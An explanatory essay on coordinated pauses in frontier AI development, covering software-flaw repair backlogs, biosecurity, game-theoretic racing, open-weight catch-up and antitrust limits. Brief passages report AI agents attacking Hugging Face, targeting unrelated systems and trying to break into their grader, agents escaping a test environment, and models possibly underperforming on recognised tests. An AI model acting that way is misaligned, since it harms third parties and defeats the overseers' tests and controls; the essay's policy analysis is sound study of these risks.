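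Anthropic later released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1, to the public, on 1 September according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. It is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but it declines high-risk cyber and biology requests or passes them to a weaker model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which is less restricted. Anthropic's restraint alone could not have given defenders a long head start, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the UK institute's expert tasks that spring.

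### Whether discovery or repair limits defence

The results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much weaker. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a notice that Openwall (2026) reproduces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a later count by the security company VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked fixed. Between the two counts, reports grew by almost 3,500 and known repairs by 120.

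These figures probably make the repair rate look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it, and they had little time to deal with the newest reports. Some reports were also duplicates. *About this dashboard* says the totals fell in November because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

But poor reports are part of the problem, because a maintainer has to read each one before rejecting it. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries in the ledger than repaired flaws. It also cited Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, one proved to be a real vulnerability. Anthropic reports far better figures, saying that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But it has also sent 3,225 findings directly to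 maintainers and acknowledges that these may include false alarms. A correct finding can also waste a maintainer's time if someone has already reported it.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The count measures flaws found and recorded, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as insecure. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If the same share applied to the 4,866 unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger, attackers would exploit about 70 of them, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones.

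Open-source projects are now limited by the work of checking and fixing flaws after they are found. Anthropic identifies human triage as the slowest step, and VulnCheck hears from company security teams and volunteers who are overwhelmed by reports. Companies with large paid teams can do much more. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Paying people to check reports and write patches would help volunteers much more than another tool for finding flaws.

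### What a delay can buy

The same arithmetic determines how much a deployment pause helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 600 flaws in a group of programs. Defenders with early access report 150 a week, so they finish in four weeks. The maintainers can repair 30 a week, so by then they have repaired 120, and 480 are waiting.

If the developer releases the model after ten weeks, half of the flaws will still be unrepaired. Finding them twice as fast would not help, because the maintainers would still have repaired only 300. Doubling the repair rate to 60 a week would fix all 600 in time. If users take four weeks to install each patch, a ten-week delay at the original repair rate protects them against only the 180 flaws repaired by week six.

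In this example, each extra week of delay lets maintainers fix another 30 flaws until week 20, when the last patch is ready. After that, further delay helps with this task only by giving users time to install the patches. A pause is therefore most useful when defenders have a definite job to finish, enough people to do it, and a way to tell when they have finished. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in cyber ability by roughly five months, which is close to the 20 weeks needed here. If maintainers take longer than that, attackers may get a comparable model before the repairs are ready, even if the original developer never releases its own.

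Delays could help biosecurity in the same way. For example, a developer might hold back a model with stronger biological abilities until the American screening rules take full effect in October 2027. Panjabi wants governments to choose observable warning signs and decide beforehand how to respond to each. Proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, for instance, would lead to wider screening. Without these decisions, officials could spend much of a pause arguing about how to use it.

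### Resilience or delay

Some people would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning defences that limit the harm whether or not an attacker has AI. A repaired flaw stays repaired after a pause would have ended, and resilience also helps against dangers unrelated to AI. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help against a pandemic of any origin. A pause can slow work on resilience by keeping useful models from defenders. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity.

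The argument is persuasive for software. A maintainer can write a patch in days, and millions of computers can install copies at almost no cost. If a patch causes trouble, the maintainer can replace it.

Biological defences take much longer to build. Researchers must develop a vaccine and test it in people, factories must produce it, and health workers must give it to each person. Hospitals need years to train staff and add wards. Even screening, which uses software and paperwork, has been slow. The US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010, and its first policy with independent verification will not take full effect until 17 years later. A society that relied on resilience alone would be exposed while it built these defences, and a single failure could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

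Delay is therefore more valuable in biology, but it would also have to last longer. A few months might be enough to repair a list of software flaws or bring a screening rule into force, but preparing a country for a new epidemic would take years. If competitors are only months behind in biology too, no developer acting alone can create a delay that long.

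## Why developers might pause together but not alone

If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose ground to the others, and the delay could last longer than any could manage alone. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most developers would rather catch up on safety before going faster. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why they might race anyway.

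### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause do not solve it, because a developer that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain by racing.

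In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table, with 2 instead of 1 for mutual racing. The table represents a view they reject, that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They caution against relying on the exact numbers, because the order of the numbers is enough to create the dilemma.

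Now suppose that racing alone carries a penalty of 2, so a developer that does it gets 2 instead of 4. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, with 3 instead of 2, but still does better by racing if B races. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing gives A an average of 3p. Racing gives A 2 if B pauses and 1 if B races, an average of 2p + (1 − p). Pausing is therefore better for A when p is above one half. If A is 60% confident that B will pause, it expects 1.8 from pausing and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from pausing and 1.4 from racing, so it races.

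A penalty of 4 would lower the required confidence to one quarter, while with a penalty of 1 or less, pausing would never be the better choice. The required confidence also depends on how bad a race would be. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's value of 2 for mutual racing and a penalty of 2, pausing would be the better choice only if confidence were above two thirds.

Once a penalty has changed the payoffs, verification can change A's choice by changing what A believes about B. Evidence that B has stopped might raise A's confidence from 40% to 60%, which is enough for A to pause. Without a penalty, the same evidence would not change A's choice, because A would still get 4 from racing alone and only 3 from pausing together. Penalties also depend on verification, since nobody can punish cheating they have not detected. If inspectors would catch a lone racer three times out of four, the expected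 penalty falls from 2 to 1.5, and the confidence A needs in order to pause rises to two thirds.

Real developers can also change their minds from month to month. A developer that breaks a pause gains 1 at first, but if its rival responds by racing, it then gets 1 a month instead of 3. The risk of losing the rival's cooperation can therefore deter cheating even without a fine, as long as cheating is discovered quickly. It won't deter a developer that thinks a month's head start could decide the race permanently.

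### Outsiders and a third developer

The payoffs include only the two developers' gains and losses. If a hurried release helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection with either company. The companies might therefore race even when the total harm far exceeded their gains. They might also agree to a pause that suited them but deprived the public of something useful, which is one reason competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Leicht and Singer note that some say the US president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

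Danger to the developers themselves makes a pause easier. If a developer that raced alone risked losing control of its own model, its expected payoff might fall from 4 to 2 even without a fine, and the developers would be in an assurance game. Convincing evidence of this danger can therefore have the same effect as a penalty.

A third developer makes a pause harder. Suppose pausing is better for A than racing only if A is more than 50% sure that all its rivals will pause. If A thinks each of two rivals is 70% likely to pause, and they decide independently, the chance that both pause is 49%, so A races. With five rivals, A would need to be about 87% sure of each.

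Several companies are close to the lead in AI capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on an index of general ability, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than at any time since February. Leicht and Singer warn that if one major developer defects from a joint slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk".

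### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a joint pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

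The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter attached no penalty to racing and gave laboratories no way to check on one another, so a developer in A's position had no new reason to stop. But incentives may not be the whole explanation, because some developers also doubted that a pause would achieve anything. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones.

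### What developers could do with the time

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers so much to study. He changed his mind partly because of an incident in the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

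Developers could use a pause to finish safeguards, as Anthropic set out to do when it delayed a model in November, and to run a full laboratory trial of a new model's biological abilities. Meanwhile, software maintainers could work through their backlog of flaws, and more DNA suppliers could begin screening orders.

Legislatures and voters also need time to decide which risks they will accept. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Companies can now release several generations of models while a parliament debates one bill.

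Slowing down might slow safety research too, since researchers may need more capable models both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the main arguments for racing. The argument applies to dangers that nobody can fully study in advance because they appear only in future models. Filters, laboratory trials and software repairs don't depend on a more capable model, so a pause aimed at biological and cyber misuse would slow the relevant safety work less than one aimed at loss of control.

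Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that slowing down might not delay progress much, because more careful work could avoid some setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. The argument is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the time saved cannot make up for a year-long halt.

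### How quickly followers could catch up

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals outside it would catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI found early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

A follower that is seven months behind has the ability the leaders had seven months ago. If the leaders pause for six months and the follower continues at the leaders' former pace, it will be about one month behind when the pause ends.

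That changes if the follower's progress depends on the leaders' releases. Followers can learn from published methods and through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the follower could advance only half as fast without new releases, it would gain three months during the pause and finish four months behind. If it could not advance at all, it would still be seven months behind, and the leaders' pause would have slowed everyone.

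Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, wherever their developers are based. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general measures of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cyber skills.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
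|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

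Raschka's figure is the most recent and is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days a month later, because a gap measured this way widens every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then shrinks suddenly. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi's weights, so it may be too high.

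If the gap is three months, an independent follower would catch up about halfway through a six-month pause. However, Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the leaders could be more than three months ahead.

Parrack replies that the American lead depends mainly on computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the laboratory's advantage could make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. At that rate, a leader whose lead had shrunk to one month would need about seven months to rebuild a seven-month lead.

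This estimate is uncertain because if more compute already made American research almost twice as fast, the gap should have been widening, and recent figures do not show that. One possible explanation is that followers save a lot of work by copying. Parrack expects the advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. He also says that a lead of a few months is worth little if China can steal the weights or distil the models. A slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

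More compute could restore a country's lead, but it would not prevent misuse if a follower published its model weights during the pause. To prevent that, the pause would have to include followers, at least once they approached a dangerous level of ability.

### What happens when a pause ends

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep developing better methods. If the compute available to a developer doubles every six months, its next model after a year's pause could use four times as much compute as its last. Without the pause, the developer would probably have trained an intermediate model first, and testers might have noticed a problem at that stage.

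A known end date makes this worse because developers can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke favours gradually raising the limit on training compute. In the example, allowing one doubling at a time would restore the intermediate model, although developers would have to wait longer to use all their chips. Governments could also restrict the preparations, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce.

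Other critics fear that a temporary halt would never end. Officials could always ask for more evidence of safety, and nobody would be blamed for a medicine that AI was never allowed to discover. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single country that wants to leave.

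An expiry date prevents a pause from continuing by default, and anyone can check whether it has arrived. But the date may come before the safeguards are ready. A condition such as expert agreement that the danger has passed fits the purpose better, but it is easier to dispute whether it has been met. Companies would try to do as little as possible to satisfy its wording, while opponents of AI might try to keep the pause in place after it had served its purpose.

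Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing it. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This plan makes a permanent halt less likely, but it postpones the hardest question, which is what evidence would be enough to relax the limit, and countries might sign because they expect different answers.

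### Who bears the cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to more deaths. Existing models would stay in use during a scaling pause, but some patients would miss treatments that only a better model could have found.

If future AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a pause that delayed them all by six months would lose 1% of the total. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered by more than about one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all those benefits. These figures are invented, and a favourable total would not help patients who died waiting for a treatment. But the example shows how people who care equally about patients can disagree about a pause because some think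 catastrophe very unlikely and others put its chance at 10% or more.

Delay could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's essay gives critics some grounds for suspicion, because he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

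Whether a pause helps the leading AI developers or their followers depends on its design. Followers gain if only the leaders stop, but the leaders keep their advantage if everyone stops where they are. A common limit on AI capability would let followers catch up with the leaders but not pass them. This would answer much of the objection that a pause entrenches the leaders, but the leaders would have to agree to lose their lead. They may be more willing if an independent body sets the limit and most closely monitors the companies approaching it.

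### Racing an authoritarian state

The case for racing is most persuasive when the rival is an authoritarian government. Its supporters believe that the first country to control AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world, so a democracy that paused would risk domination by its rival as well as a loss of market share. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

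Amodei, who opposes a halt partly for this reason, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front encourage its competitors to race.

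Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI might bring world domination, and still conclude that racing is a mistake. A country that races sacrifices safety, so the winner might lose control of its own AI. A rival that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else, and argue that when one country races, others become more likely to race too.

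Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. The assurance game gives the same result, since racing is worth 1 and pausing is worth 0 when p, the chance that the opponent pauses, is zero. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether China's decision is already fixed. People who think it is believe any American restraint would give China an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could change China's decision.

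Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's call for pacing by describing it as "fearmongering". Chinese experts told Qi that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make racing less attractive to China, but it would give Beijing no reason to believe that American developers would stop, and it might confirm the suspicion that the real aim was to hold China back.

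## A joint pause triggered by test results

The 2023 open letter asked every developer to stop immediately, whether or not its own models had shown any danger. Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a pause that depends on evidence. Developers would keep working until a model failed a test for dangerous abilities. The company that built it would then stop certain work, and its rivals would stop similar work.

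Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a laboratory should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous abilities. But a laboratory might not pause unless it is confident that its rivals will too. The scheme is meant to create that confidence by settling in advance when everyone will pause.

### One model through the five steps

Suppose a company called Alder is training a model called Heron. Its rivals, Birch and Cedar, are training their own models, and all three have hired the same outside auditor.

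The scheme begins when the auditor tests whether Heron can help untrained people with dangerous biological work. The auditor wrote the tests with advice from the companies. A high score counts as a failure because it means the model has the dangerous ability, but a failure does not yet require anything to stop.

Heron fails, and the auditor tells Alder to pause. Alder stops training and fine-tuning Heron and postpones any scheduled training runs. It cannot release Heron or similar models, and it restricts access to similar ones that customers already use. It also stops publishing related research because it might help others build the same ability. Alaga and Schuett think Alder should probably stop doing that research as well, but they are less sure.

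The auditor then notifies Birch and Cedar. Birch's model is similar to Heron, so Birch stops the same kinds of work. Cedar's model is much less capable, and the auditor lets Cedar continue. Neither rival needs to know how Alder built Heron.

During the pause, Alder isolates Heron from other computers and guards its weights more closely against theft. Alder's staff and the auditor work out why the model failed. They try to make it safer and choose safeguards for its eventual release, such as limits on who can use it. Alder does most of the work because it has the model, while the auditor supervises. Birch looks for the same problem in its own model but stays out of Alder's investigation, because taking part would expose trade secrets and raise questions under competition law.

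Finally, the auditor tests Heron again. If it passes, Alder may resume training, and Birch may resume once the auditor is satisfied with its model too.

Companies already do parts of this. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already warn one another about dangerous abilities, but a member that receives a warning can carry on as before.

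### Four versions, from public pressure to law

Heron's story follows the version of a joint pause with a shared auditor. Alaga and Schuett describe three other versions, which differ mainly in who can make a company pause.

| Version | Commitment | Who decides when work resumes | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | None, only public pressure | Each developer | Could start immediately | Nobody can make a developer stop |
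| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together | Needs negotiation among rivals | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor | Needs contracts, but then one body can act quickly | Developers must trust the auditor with very costly decisions |
| Legal duty | Law, with fines | A regulator | Slowest to introduce | Lobbying, or a regulator that does not enforce the law |

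With voluntary pausing, companies publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders have time to object. A single alarming incident might cause enough outcry to stop several companies. But a company that runs its own tests can design them so that its model passes, and one that fears bad publicity may publish little. Public attention can also fade. Outsiders also cannot object to a model they do not know about, such as one a company supplies privately to a single customer. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions.

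A pausing agreement adds contractual penalties and an independent arbitrator. The penalty has to exceed what pausing would cost the developer. If releasing a model ten weeks early would earn a company $2 billion, a $500 million penalty would not deter it. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership, which would spare developers from negotiating directly with each other.

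Alaga and Schuett consider a shared auditor a good compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. The auditor would apply the same tests to every company and would be less biased than a company's own staff. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do this, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now has evaluators inside Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they would have much of the access a shared auditor needs, but no authority to stop any of them.

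A single auditor may be hard to maintain, however, because auditing is profitable and other firms would enter the market. A developer could then choose the auditor with the easiest tests. If several auditors took part, they would need a common standard for what counts as a failed test and a duty to pass on one another's warnings. An auditor might also hesitate to call a pause if it expected the client to sue for lost revenue.

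A legal duty to pause would give the decision to a public authority that could demand documents and impose fines. Alaga and Schuett want governments to introduce one eventually, but warn that legislation takes time and companies may lobby for weak rules. Three years later, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not give officials the power to hold back a model.

### Which result should trigger a pause

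Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but a threshold that is too high would miss the models the scheme is meant to catch.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with good tests. Suppose six companies each test five harmless models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a model. The chance of at least one false alarm a year would then be 45%, and a single false alarm could stop several companies. If rivals had to stop only after a second, independent test gave the same result, the chance of a false alarm stopping them would fall to about 1% a year. But if each test catches 95% of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 90%. One compromise is for the model's own developer to stop after the first failure and for its rivals to stop after the second.

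The companies would also have to agree on what they are testing for, since their own thresholds differ. They would have to specify whether uncertainty, such as OpenAI's about Critical cyber abilities in 2026, would require all of them to pause or only the company that reports it.

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, learned the value of an agreed trigger in 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because the team had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained spread from person to person, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand helped them avoid overreacting and guarded against missing a real emergency.

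Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with a measure to go with it:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. Independent evaluators should test models for this before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing tools in biological design software.
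- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Governments should then extend screening to more suppliers and laboratories.

None of these measures is a pause. Testing and tracing are also ways to detect the first two signs, so they would have to be in place before those signs appeared. But the signs could improve Alaga and Schuett's scheme as triggers because they concern what people can do with a model, which matters more than whether it answers a dangerous question. The first sign would suit a joint pause best, since evaluators could look for it in a controlled trial before release. The second might appear only after a model was in use, when a pause could no longer prevent the first attempt.

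A company can try to avoid any trigger it knows about. A developer might train its model to pass the test while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test material secret and using long tests with human participants, which are harder to rehearse. Such tests also take longer, and the results must arrive while there is still time to pause. The scheme depends on good tests, and a model that recognised a test and underperformed on it would not trigger a pause.

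Companies might also want to trigger a pause dishonestly. A leading company could falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Open testing methods and whistleblower protections would make this riskier, since several teams would probably have to take part in the deception.

### Which work has to stop

Rivals have to pause only "similar" models, but Alaga and Schuett do not say how similar a model must be. They mention design, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity. Companies keep many of these details secret, and comparing models this way can be misleading. A small model trained on the answers of a larger one might have the same dangerous ability despite using far less compute.

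Comparing abilities directly would be more reliable. The auditor could give each rival's frontier model the test that Heron failed, and end the pause for any model that passed. Birch would then have to stop for only as long as the test took, unless its model was dangerous. The companies would still need a rough rule for deciding which models to test, but a mistake in that rule would delay them by days or weeks instead of months.

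A pause on work inside a company is harder to define. Alaga and Schuett want a pause to cover training as well as release, which goes further than Google's framework. Isolating Heron would also prevent Alder's programmers from using it to build its successor. But Alder could assign the idle chips to another project, and Alaga and Schuett advise companies to plan for that. If that project produced a model with the same ability, the pause would have achieved little.

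A company also can't always separate safety work from work that makes a model more capable. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting the compute and data available for safety work during a pause, and limiting how much more capable the model may become. Tight limits would slow the repairs, however, so the auditor would have to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of a more capable model, and nobody can measure either risk well.

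### Who ends the pause

Every participant has a financial interest in the decision to resume. Alder wants to resume early, Birch wants to resume before Alder, and Cedar may be happy for both to wait. If each company decides for itself, those whose models did not fail will probably resume first. A joint vote would let companies decide how long a competitor must stay out of the market. A third party avoids both problems if it does not depend on any one company for its income.

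The condition for resuming should be stricter than the condition for continuing. If the limit were 60% for both and Heron failed with a score of 61%, Alder could make a trivial change, score 59% and resume. Alaga and Schuett suggest requiring the model to pass a harder and more varied set of tests. For instance, the auditor might require a score below 40% on new questions, along with proof that the safeguards work.

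Some models may never pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a model could be so dangerous that stopping its training is not enough, or that making it safe might require a completely different approach. If Alder cannot fix Heron, Birch should not have to wait indefinitely. An agreement could let each company resume when its own model passes, and let the auditor extend Alder's pause separately.

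The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the same questions in a 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successors. It wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had done so.

### Objections to the scheme

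*Coordinated Pausing* itself lists several ways the scheme could do harm. Companies might treat it as sufficient and neglect other precautions. A pause over a danger that turned out to be slight might make people ignore the next warning. Like any halt in training, a pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up much during a pause. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit the supply of chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage companies from building powerful language models. This judgement has aged worse than their others. The limits on chips still matter, but Chinese companies now publish some of the best open-weight models. By one recent measure, the best of them is only about three months behind the leading closed model, so even a ten-week pause could use up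 most of the lead.

Participants also could not publish the weights of frontier models. This would exclude the makers of the leading open-weight models unless they changed how they release them. The scheme would then leave out the companies that cannot correct a mistake after releasing a model.

Investors might object too, although Alaga and Schuett think this is manageable if all the leading developers take part, because investors would have few better places to put their money. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay in November 2026, which gives their view some support.

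### Why competition law may forbid a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, regardless of justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

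Suppose two bakeries agree to close every Monday so they can charge more on the other days. A court would rule the agreement illegal without considering whether the bakers had a good reason to close. If the bakeries instead shared the cost of a machine that tests flour, a court would consider whether the arrangement helped or hurt their customers.

A joint pause looks more like the Monday closure, because competitors agree to stop developing and selling products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) finds that the legal risk varies between the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

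Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk, because a company that stops on its own has not made an agreement with anyone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that courts do not normally find an agreement when competitors merely watch and respond to one another. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk, because the parties promise to limit what they supply, and a court might declare it illegal in itself.

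The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend under antitrust law because each company signs a contract only with the auditor, and the tests are meant to be objective. Lawyers could also cite a college sports case in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams need some common rules to compete at all. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might see an agreement between competitors made through the auditor. Only a legal duty to pause would remove this problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other.

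A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided that competition generally gives better results, so judges would not consider whether it was too dangerous for one profession.

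AI companies would similarly have to argue that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe. Under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition, so evidence that a pause would prevent an epidemic might not help the companies. Felstead allows that courts could treat AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. A short pause after a failed test is also a narrower restriction than a standing ban on price competition. But companies can't be sure that a judge would accept either distinction.

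The features that make a pause work also increase its risk under competition law. Developers will be more confident that their rivals will stop if there is a written commitment, a duty to report failed tests, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The safest alternative legally is for each company to make its own promise without discussing it with the others, which Alaga and Schuett also suggest. But such promises would give developers much less reason to trust their rivals.

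A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit must pay three times the damage it caused. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $30, the companies would owe $900 million. State attorneys general can sue as well, even if federal officials decide not to.

The fear of such cases already limits cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that competition law had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, though they had a strong commercial reason to work on this together because distillation helps rivals copy American models.

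### The request for a waiver and the subscribers' suit

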